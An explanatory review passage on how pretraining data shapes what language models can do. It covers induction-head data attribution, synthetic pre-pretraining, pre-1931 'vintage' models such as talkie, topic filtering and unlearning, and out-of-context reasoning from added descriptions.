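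Exact matching also misses text that expresses the same procedure differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at placing the true source near the top of its results, because each new name interrupts the match. The JavaScript slope function would be hard to find by exact matching from an answer that contains only numbers and English.

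OLMoTrace can search a whole corpus and establish that a phrase is in it, while influence functions can connect an answer to a document with different wording, but only within a sample and with uncertain accuracy. For a step such as 5 + 4 = 9, a researcher could use text search to find every document that contains it and then calculate influence scores for those documents alone. This would avoid the problem of a small sample, but the researcher would still have to retrain the model without those documents to show that its answer depended on them.

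## Induction heads and the text that produces them

Ruis and colleagues estimated which documents influenced a model's answers but did not pretrain a model without those documents. Researchers have now run that kind of test for a much simpler procedure. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the procedure predicts B when A appears again. An attention head that does this is called an *induction head*.

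Hardly any web page explains this rule, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm appears in the corpus with a name and an explanation. A model therefore has to learn the rule from the large amount of text that follows it, such as news stories in which the same surname keeps following the same first name.

### Two heads and six tokens

Suppose a text begins "Nora Quill left early. Nora", with one token for each word and one for the full stop. Even if the name Nora Quill never appeared in its training text, a model can still predict "Quill" next by using two attention heads in different layers.

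The first is a *previous-token head*. From each position, it attends to the position before and copies information about the token there:

| Position | Token | Information the head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora | none |
| 2 | Quill | comes after "Nora" |
| 3 | left | comes after "Quill" |
| 4 | early | comes after "left" |
| 5 | . | comes after "early" |
| 6 | Nora | comes after "." |

The induction head is in a later layer, so it can use this information. At position 6 the current token is "Nora", and the head scores how well each position matches "comes after Nora", then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If position 2 scores 4 and the other five positions score 0, position 2 gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 5), or about 92%. The head therefore copies mostly from position 2, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

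Each head has four sets of weights. The query and key weights determine where it attends, and the value and output weights determine what it copies.

The same two heads work for any pair of tokens. To test for them, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that memorised phrases can't help. They then measure the *prefix-matching score*, or induction score, which is how much attention goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

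### Explaining where the heads come from

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are a main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, linked in-context learning to properties of the training data, including burstiness. A word is bursty if it occurs several times close together and then not for a long while, as a surname in a news story does.

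Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to particular pieces of training text and then retrained models to check the result. They adapted the influence function that Ruis and colleagues used, replacing the answer's loss with a score for what one head does and comparing gradients only for that head's own weights. In their smallest model, those weights are about 16,000 of the 14 million parameters.

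The researchers score an induction head on random blocks of tokens that repeat. Whenever a token recurs, they measure how strongly the head's output favours the token that followed it last time. In the six-token example, that token would be "Quill". For a previous-token head, the score is the average share of attention on the preceding token. Of the head's weights, only the query and key weights affect this score.

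Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores for the part of training in which the induction heads form. Scores from a finished model may miss that formation. In the 14M model, the induction score rises steeply between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. The researchers examined every training sequence from steps 1,000 to 1,999, about a million in all, rather than a sample that could have left out a rare but important one.

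### Deleting and repeating the top-ranked text

They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the original settings and data order. In some runs they effectively deleted the highest-ranked sequences by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. They chose about 10% of the sequences from the period under study, which for the 14M model is less than 0.1% of Pythia's full training run.

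Deleting these sequences delayed or weakened both induction heads and previous-token heads, and repeating them made both form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect on either.

Chen and colleagues tested whether text ranks highly only because it repeats itself. They built a stricter control set for the induction heads, with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and a similar mix of sources. The sequences chosen by influence still had a larger effect, so the ranking reflects more than short repeated phrases.

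They also checked that the induction score reflects what the head contributes. In the 14M model, they switched the head off and measured how much the score of the correct next token dropped on a copying task. Across training runs, this drop followed the same pattern as the induction score.

### What the influential text looks like

The top-ranked sequences include XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and apparently meaningless text, such as the string "Aczg" repeated over and over. One sequence is a settings file for computer terminal colours, in which each colour's long encoded value differs from the others in only a few places.

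Another top-ranked sequence contains names from a computer program, encoded in rot-13, including "naqebvq", which decodes to "android". A model can benefit from this text without decoding it, because when the beginning of a long coded name recurs, an induction head can predict the rest by copying. Like the other examples, this sequence contains no explanation of the copying rule.

Among sequences with a positive influence score, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. The same sequences tended to influence different induction heads. When the researchers selected text using one head in the 14M model and retrained, the other induction heads changed too. The selected text therefore supports the copying procedure in general, not just one head's version of it.

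In the 160M model, the heads interacted in more complicated ways. One head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, apparently taking over its role. Researchers who tracked only the first head could conclude that the model had lost the procedure.

Chen and colleagues also ranked training text for two larger models, OLMo-2 1B and 7B. Some of the top examples were lists with a common format, such as months followed by numbers, or search phrases that differ by one misspelt letter. This may mean that heads in larger models respond to repeated structure as well as repeated tokens. But the researchers did not retrain these models, so there is no evidence yet that this text causes the heads to form.

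### Why the final scores converged

The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted the influential text or repeated it, so the text evidently affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the training text contributes one unit of progress per step and a head forms after 1,000 units. If the top-ranked sequences supply half the progress, deleting them leaves half a unit per step, so the head takes 2,000 steps to form. Repeating them raises progress to 1.5 units per step, so the head takes about 667 steps. The head forms in all three cases because copying also helps predict the remaining text.

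The distribution of influential text supports this account. In the 14M model, it was spread evenly over the training steps and did not become more common just before the induction score rose. Influential sequences from earlier or later steps could also replace those from the middle of the rise. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences during this period, the score still rose somewhat.

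Changing the text had a more lasting effect in Li and Sreedhar's experiments on "a" and "an", but their edited text also trained the model to do the opposite of the rule. Deleting repetitive text only removes examples that favor induction heads, without training the model against copying.

Chen and colleagues ranked and deleted text from a short part of training, and the rest of the corpus still contained XML, LaTeX and repeated names. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen in a corpus with no such repetition, where induction heads might never form.

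### In-context learning changes too

The researchers measured in-context learning with a score that Olsson and colleagues had introduced:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − average loss over the first 50 tokens

If the average loss is 4.0 at the start of a document and 3.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the earlier text.

This score improved when Chen and colleagues repeated the text that favours induction heads, and got worse when they deleted it. They regard this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else could affect both.

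That possibility is important because the researchers changed the heads only indirectly, by changing the text. Any mechanism that uses earlier text helps predict repetitive documents, so other mechanisms may have grown stronger at the same time. In 2025, Crosbie and Shutova ran a more direct test by switching off the heads in trained models, and found that the models became worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. The two experiments make a reasonably strong case that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they don't show how much of it depends on them.

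### Building the pattern artificially

If the pattern matters more than the meaning, artificial text with the same patterns should also help the heads form. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential sequences for the 14M model and had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe their structure. This produced about 900 patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program for each pattern to generate new examples, which the researchers added to the training data of all four models.

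| Model | Induction score without synthetic text | With synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

These scores measure how far the heads had developed by the end of the period under study, not their final strength. Patterns derived from the 160M model itself raised its score only to 0.521, less than patterns from the 14M model did. A small model may therefore be good enough to find useful text for a larger one, at least for a mechanism this simple.

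In the 14M model, synthetic examples worked better than influential natural text when Chen and colleagues added up to 50,000 sequences, but natural text worked better at 100,000. They attribute the reversal to the limited variety of the synthetic patterns. The added sequences had no noticeable effect on the models' general language modelling or factual knowledge.

### Training on data with no language

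Some researchers train a network on data that contains no language before they train it on text, a stage they call *pre-pretraining*. The idea is that the network learns general procedures, such as tracking what came earlier, and then reuses them for language.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of cells that change over time. In a cellular automaton, every cell updates at once according to a rule that depends on the cells around it. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. Here is a tiny one, in which each cell takes the value of its left neighbour and the first cell takes the value of the last:

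| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 1 |

A reader who works out the rule from these rows can predict that the next is 1 1 0 0. Lee and colleagues used larger grids, with 12 by 12 cells and ten possible states per cell, and a new rule for every sequence. Each rule was a very small neural network with random weights. A model could not memorise so many rules, so to predict the next grid it had to infer the rule from the earlier grids in the sequence.

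After 164 million tokens of this data, the researchers replaced the parts of the network specific to that data's vocabulary and trained it on ordinary text. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average of −log p, so lower is better. With 1.6 billion parameters, a model trained on the automata first had a perplexity of 13.82 on web text, compared with 14.66 for one that wasn't. Depending on the text, models without the extra stage needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach their final perplexity as models with it.

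Gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. On a school mathematics test, the share of problems that models solved when given 32 attempts at each rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Scores on a programming test did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the attention layers. When Lee and colleagues reset these layers to random values before training on text, the model lost more of its advantage than when they reset other parts. They also found 22 times as many heads with induction-like attention after training on automata as in networks with random weights. This shows that the first half of the six-token procedure, attending to the right place, can develop without language. Because the comparison was with untrained networks, it doesn't show that automata are better than text at producing this attention.

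#### Formal derivations

Pre-pretraining data can also demonstrate named rules of logic. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) generated derivations from 247 rules, including modus ponens, which derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. The model learnt to predict the next step of a derivation from the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to reach, all written in symbols.

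The researchers gave a model with 254 million parameters about 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations, followed by about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with models that had started on bracket-matching or on simple algorithms such as sorting, and with one that had trained only on text:

| First stage | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
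| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Simple algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The model that began with derivations reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model trained only on text. It also remained more accurate when the researchers removed 40% of its weights. However, training on sorting and similar algorithms did not improve accuracy on the language tasks, so training on a useful procedure is not enough by itself.

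The large gain from derivations needs confirmation. Each row comes from a single training run, and the two models with the same perplexity differ by seven points in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80%. This could favour those models because it excludes any task that only the text-trained model learnt well.

#### Grammar or retrieval?

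The gains might not come from the procedures the synthetic data was meant to teach. Earlier researchers suggested that bracket-matching prepares a model for grammar, because sentences also contain nested parts. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), using models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Benchmark scores improved in most settings, but they did not consistently track the models' grammatical ability. Scores improved only with synthetic tasks that also improved long-range retrieval, which the researchers tested by having a model repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text.

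Repeating a list is the kind of task an induction head can do, so the result fits the idea that these models learn to copy from earlier text before they encounter language. However, a retrieval score doesn't show which heads are responsible.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tested a wider range of data for an initial training stage, including music, protein sequences and random numbers, before training small models on English, Dutch and Chinese. Of these, music and artificial grammars lowered the loss on text the most, and the best models needed only about 60% of the usual number of tokens to match the baseline. But most benchmark scores did not reliably improve, and an initial stage on English Wikipedia lowered the loss much more than any of the other data.

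Training first on random numbers also lowered the loss slightly. Random numbers contain no pattern for a model to carry over to language, so at least part of the benefit may come from moving the weights to a better starting point.

### The October 2026 critique

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee's experiments with a 400M model and found a similar benefit, with perplexity 5.4% lower after training on automata. They then changed only the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, reducing their standard deviation from 1 to 0.02. This lowered the perplexity of the model trained only on text by 9.0%, more than the automata had. With the new starting values, training on automata no longer made a measurable difference.

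Lee and colleagues had already tested whether starting values could explain their result. They tried two other ways of setting the initial weights, and neither reproduced the gain. Those two tests didn't rule out other ways of setting the weights, and a simple change by Stern and colleagues removed the gain. But they didn't search again for the best amount of automata data after the change, so a different amount might still have helped in that experiment.

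They did make such a search in a second set of experiments, with 336M-parameter models and different amounts of text. Adding either automata or bracket data to a fixed amount of text helped when there were 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even against the best-tuned baseline. With a billion tokens, the advantage was gone. One would expect this if the synthetic data teaches something early that a model would soon learn from text anyway.

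#### Spending the same computing power on text

Training on synthetic data uses computation that could go toward training on more text. Stern and colleagues therefore fixed the total amount of computation and gave 1%, 5% or, in one setting, 10% of it to synthetic data. None of these splits gave a lower loss on ordinary text than using all the computation for text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them repeatedly worked better than using part of the computation for synthetic data. Synthetic data made from automata or brackets also did not help an 881M-parameter model with a budget of 50 billion tokens.

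A few benchmark scores did improve at the smallest budgets. On one collection of tests, the score rose from 0.088 to 0.108 when the model first trained on an artificial language that required it to look up values given earlier. But training first on ordinary web text raised the score to 0.106, so there is little reason to credit the artificial language in particular.

This conflicts with Lee's finding that automata work better than an equal amount of text. How researchers run the comparison may partly explain the conflict. Earlier studies restarted the optimizer between the two stages, even when both consisted of text. Stern and colleagues found that this restart made the text-only model worse, and they avoided it in their own comparison.

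The critique doesn't settle whether larger models benefit. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied models with up to 7 billion parameters and found gains on benchmarks, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss on text. But Yamaguchi's group did not vary the starting values, and most of their results come from single runs. Repeating their experiments with better starting values would show whether the gains remain. Stern and colleagues also didn't test formal derivations, so Cheng's results still lack the same check.

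#### Does the model keep what it learnt?

Stern and colleagues also tracked how well models predicted the synthetic data after training switched to text. Performance began to fall immediately. It also fell for computer code, although code shares many words with ordinary text. When the researchers instead mixed the same data into training throughout, as 5% of every batch, the models kept improving on it, but the mixing did not reliably make them better at language.

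A model can forget how to predict automata and still keep a procedure it learnt from them. For example, it might forget which cell patterns are common but keep the heads that copy from earlier in a sequence. Researchers could test this by following individual induction heads from the synthetic stage into the text stage, as Chen and colleagues did within ordinary pretraining.

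## Models trained without a subject

Zhao's unlearned models may have kept part of an algorithm or learnt to avoid the idea behind it. A model never trained on the algorithm would have neither problem. Unlearning researchers already use such models as their standard. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) calls retraining from scratch without the unwanted data a "golden baseline".

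The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²² operations for a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues studied 20 algorithms, and leaving out each one separately would take 20 such runs for every model. Researchers also have to find all the text on the subject. A search for "Dijkstra" would miss a route-planning program that uses the algorithm without naming it, while a broader filter would remove a lot of unrelated text.

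One way to avoid the search is to train only on text written before the subject existed, but this also removes everything else written since then.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a "vintage" language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose 1931 because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States. Electronic computers came later, so the corpus should contain no computer programs.

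For comparison, they trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web text that includes code. The two models differ in far more than their exposure to programming, so any single difference between their scores is hard to explain.

### Learning Python from the prompt

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems from OpenAI. Each problem gives the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and a program tests the model's solution. Levine and colleagues used it to test pairs of vintage and web models with the same architecture, trained with different amounts of computation. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompts as examples because the vintage models had no other way to learn the language.

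The score is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 tries. This measure is lenient because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once.

The vintage models did far worse than the web models but improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. The web models weren't strong programmers either, since the chart goes up only to 25%. Every correct program from a vintage model was either one simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

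A model can produce much of a slightly changed example by copying, as induction heads do. The improvement with scale could therefore come from better copying as well as from a growing ability to program. If larger vintage models began to solve problems with no close match among the examples, that would help settle the question.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. It had apparently not appeared by September, when their web page still described it as planned. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper from that month on using such models to study the human mind, also counted the 13B talkie among the largest of its kind.

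### One changed character

The most interesting success involves a rotation cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. The central part of the encoding function is

> (ord(ch) + 5 − ord("a")) % 26 + ord("a")

Here "ord" turns a character into its code number, which is 97 for "a", and "% 26" takes the remainder after division by 26. The code number for "x" is 120, and 120 + 5 − 97 is 28, which leaves a remainder of 2. Adding 97 gives 99, the code number for "c".

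The vintage model copied the function and changed the + before the 5 to a −. For "c", the new function calculates 99 − 5 − 97 = −3. In Python, the remainder of −3 divided by 26 is 23, and adding 97 gives 120, so the result is "x" again.

Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". The model could have learnt about inverses from old text, because schoolbooks taught that subtraction undoes addition long before 1931. People had also long written about ciphers. The model may therefore have had to connect familiar ideas to an unfamiliar notation, which would be a real but modest achievement.

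There are simpler explanations, though. The model had to copy the function and make one change in the right place. If it gave the minus sign a probability of only 1% there and copied everything else reliably, it would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Levine and colleagues don't report how many tries succeeded. A loose association between the word "decode" and taking something away might also be enough to make the minus sign more probable.

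The edit also works partly because of how Python handles negative numbers. In C, the remainder of −3 is −3, so the same edit would give wrong results for the first five letters of the alphabet. The model had no information about Python's rule unless the examples in the prompt happened to show it.

Other ciphers could separate these explanations. If a cipher reverses the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "z" and "b" becomes "y", encoding and decoding are the same operation, and a model that changes a sign whenever it is asked to decode would fail. It would also fail if a cipher multiplies each letter's position by 3. The decoder then has to multiply by 9, not −3, because 3 × 9 = 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

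### Training on programs afterwards

A model that missed programming in pretraining can still learn some of it later. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-coder* is talkie trained further on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems. On a test built from real software bugs, it solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks, or 4.48% (± 0.69 points). The web twin also trained on records from this collection, though perhaps in a different way. It scored 5.75% (± 1.04 points), according to Featherless' *talkie web coder* page.

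The twin models' scores are much closer here than they seemed on HumanEval. With enough demonstrations, pretraining on text about programming may make little difference to this skill. But both scores are so low that the test may be too hard to show an advantage, and a model that has already learned Python might need far fewer demonstrations to reach the same score.

### Why talkie knows less than its twin

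On tests of general knowledge, talkie scored below its twin. The gap shrank by roughly half when Levine and colleagues removed questions about things that nobody knew in 1930. The twins did similarly well on basic language understanding and numeracy, so a model evidently doesn't need modern web text to learn simple work with numbers.

The wording of tests may explain some of the remaining gap. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *A Language Model from 1913* using TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model they trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They took questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing from HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They then had a modern language model rewrite some of these questions in older prose, so that "baking cookies" could become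 "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Accuracy with modern wording | With older wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The change for talkie was not statistically significant, but both modern models lost a good deal of accuracy. Modern wording may therefore help talkie's twin more than it hurts talkie. Removing anachronistic questions doesn't correct for this, because a question about an old subject such as fishing can still use modern wording.

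#### Badly scanned text

Text quality also matters. All of talkie's corpus comes from paper, and software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on conventionally scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

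Conventional scanning software has particular trouble with complicated layouts, so it has probably garbled tables and worked sums more than ordinary prose. If talkie fails at a procedure that people described before 1931, the description may have been in its corpus but unreadable. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of the cutoff.

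#### Questions from talkie's own period

On questions about the past, the modern twin is the one that lacks relevant text. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a test of 866 questions, with answers mostly taken from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. A question might ask for a fact in an encyclopedia of 1897 or for a missing sentence in a book of the period. The researchers measured how probable each model found the authentic answer compared with several wrong or anachronistic ones:

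| Type of question | talkie | Web twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing for a given social context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Underwood and colleagues warn that style can decide the result in the upper two rows, because the answers are long and a modern model assigns higher probability to modern prose. The bottom row is better evidence about knowledge, and talkie leads by about ten points there. Which of the two models has more knowledge therefore depends on the period the questions cover.

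When the models had to write their own answers, the chat version of talkie got 22.6% on the knowledge questions, compared with 96.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model trained on modern text. Even talkie's base model, which often preferred the authentic answer when it was one of the options, scored only 20.3% when it had to produce one. Lucky guesses among the options partly explain the gap, but a model may also hold information that it can't put into an answer.

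### Leaks from after the cutoff

Filtering text by date is simpler than filtering it by topic, but some later text still gets through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, although it got some dates wrong. The 13B model can also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

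Levine and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove documents that contain anachronistic phrases. Some modern documents are misdated in library records, and some old books have later introductions or footnotes. Both can bring recent facts into the corpus if the classifier misses them.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the models knew from after their cutoffs by asking about 1,744 historical events. An answer counted if it showed knowledge beyond what was in the question, even if the year was wrong:

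| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 53.3% of 719 | 0.9% of 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM, one of two chat versions | 20.3% of 576 | 0.6% of 1,168 |

TypewriterLM recalled about seven of the later events and talkie about nine. These low counts are weak evidence that little later text leaked into the corpora, because a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff would also miss most of what had leaked. Relative to its recall of earlier events, TypewriterLM did no better than talkie, despite its creators' extra precautions. The counts are too small to show which corpus is cleaner.

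Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to their source. Their filter used the main date in a library's catalogue, which for a journal can be the year it began, so later volumes of long-running journals got through. The model learned about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from two such leaks.

A journal that began in the nineteenth century could also contain an article about early computers. The vintage models' poor Python results suggest that little code leaked into talkie's corpus, but outsiders couldn't check this by searching the corpus. In May 2026, talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed three models and no public training data.

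Modern influence can also come from post-training. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias to teach talkie to answer questions, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the style of online lists after this stage. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues instead allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from common function words, though modern models still helped write and select the training questions. The base models haven't gone through post-training, so they are safer for testing what a corpus can teach.

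### Removing one topic from a modern corpus

Filtering a single topic out of modern text keeps the period, the style and most of the quality the same. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from training corpora, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of the topic, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

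The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the topic. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, failed with less than a tenth as much training. When Deeb and Roger retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost, it recovered most of the others too. This is good evidence that leaving text out of pretraining removes more knowledge than unlearning does.

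But the filtered models could still use information about the topic in the prompt, and Zhao's unlearned models could turn a step-by-step hint into a program. A model can therefore lack a piece of knowledge but still have the general skills needed to apply it.

Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They removed medical content either by dropping whole documents or by filtering individual tokens. If a biography contains one paragraph about its subject's illness, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole book, while a token filter can exclude only the medical details. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than dropping documents.

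The effect also grew with model size. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The filtered model could still learn some medicine from passages that the filter missed and from related subjects such as biology.

Neither study removed a named algorithm. That would probably be harder, because a filter would have to recognise what a text does as well as what it is about.

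### Passages that models complete after their removal

Even a specific passage can be difficult to remove. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first 25 tokens. They found 151,598 for the 1.6B model, deleted them from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch and tested it on the same passages.

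When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the passages, the new models could still complete up to 40% of them. The researchers then used stricter filters that also deleted partial matches. The strictest removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the models still completed about 1%.

Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one, such as copies with small differences that the filter had missed. With stricter filters, more of the surviving passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular passage. They found no case that required more creative generalisation.

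A model can learn a passage from damaged copies. In one experiment, researchers took a recent text of about 1,000 characters, created up to 2,000 versions of it and replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones. After further training on these versions, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original word for word. No single version contained the whole text, but together they contained all the information in it.

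A procedure can survive filtering in the same way, spread over texts that each contain part of it. To claim that a model has never encountered Dijkstra's algorithm, a researcher therefore has to specify what is missing from the corpus:

| What the researcher removes | What may remain | What a correct solution would show |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Dijkstra" | Explanations and programs that don't use the name | The model doesn't need the name |
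| All explanations and programs too | Tables of distances worked out step by step | The model doesn't need a description |
| All worked examples too | Prim's algorithm, arithmetic, maps and timetables | The model can build a method from related knowledge |

Talkie's corpus comes close to the bottom row for this algorithm, since Dijkstra published it in 1959. A researcher could give talkie the four-town road problem in plain English, to avoid the difficulty of Python, and then use larger road networks on which guessing rarely works. If talkie failed, its twin's results would help explain why. If the twin had read about the algorithm and also failed, that would suggest the problem was too hard for models of this size and training.

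## Models trained on added descriptions

Researchers can also add text to a model's training data instead of removing it. If the added text describes something invented, such as a chatbot that doesn't exist, the model can only have learned about it from that text. Researchers can therefore test whether a description alone changes what the model does. This is hard to test with Dijkstra's algorithm because the web is full of worked examples of it.

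*Out-of-context reasoning* means using information that appeared in the training documents but is absent from the prompt. For example, a training document might state that a certain chatbot speaks German. If the prompt only names the chatbot, the model has to retrieve that statement and act on it, whereas if the prompt asks for German, the model only has to follow an instruction. These tests usually require the model to answer directly, because if it could write out its reasoning, it could first recall the statement and then follow it like an instruction.

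### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues ran the first clear test in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots' answers. The researchers then asked the models to answer as each chatbot.

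After training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each sentence, the model scored 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots' behaviour did not help unless the training data also contained paraphrases. One possible reason is that a model can memorise a repeated sentence as a string of words, while paraphrases share only their content.

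Accuracy increased with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Some of this increase is unrelated to memory, because smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. Even the smallest models learnt to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they improved much less at acting on them.

The task was harder when models had to combine two facts. Some documents stated that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and others stated that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent AI's assistant. The best model scored 9% across the seven tasks. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts.

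A description that rarely affects direct answers can still affect later training. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with this reward:

reward = positive sentiment (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, models trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote 88% of their reviews in German, and their average reward was 9.16. Models trained without those descriptions never learned to get the bonus, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94.

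GPT-3 could already write German, so the description only had to connect a new name to an existing skill. A description of an unfamiliar algorithm would also have to supply the steps. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with no examples in pretraining would be a harder test.

### Rules without demonstrations

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test with an invented programming language, "Python 4". Every line of Python 4 ends in two semicolons, and the language has a third value, Perhaps, besides True and False. They trained models with 12 to 110 billion parameters on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on solved problems that demonstrated four of its rules. As fine-tuning went on, the models used these four rules more often, but their use of four other rules, which the solved problems did not demonstrate,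 declined.

A second experiment compared descriptions with demonstrations more directly. The model had to assign crews to trading voyages under an invented charter with seven clauses. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five clauses, and the researchers tested the other two:

| Model | Followed the other two clauses, no charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
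| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Many of the charter documents contained worked examples of these two clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with the same amount of pure description, the gain shrank in both models. Descriptions therefore had some effect, but the models learned the rules better from worked examples. Most conditions had only one training run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

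### From examples to a statement of the rule

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite direction, from demonstrations to a description. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless name such as "rkadzu". One training example has input 19 and output 6, which fits division by 3 with the remainder dropped, but also many other functions. No example contained a definition, so the model had to combine many examples to identify each function.

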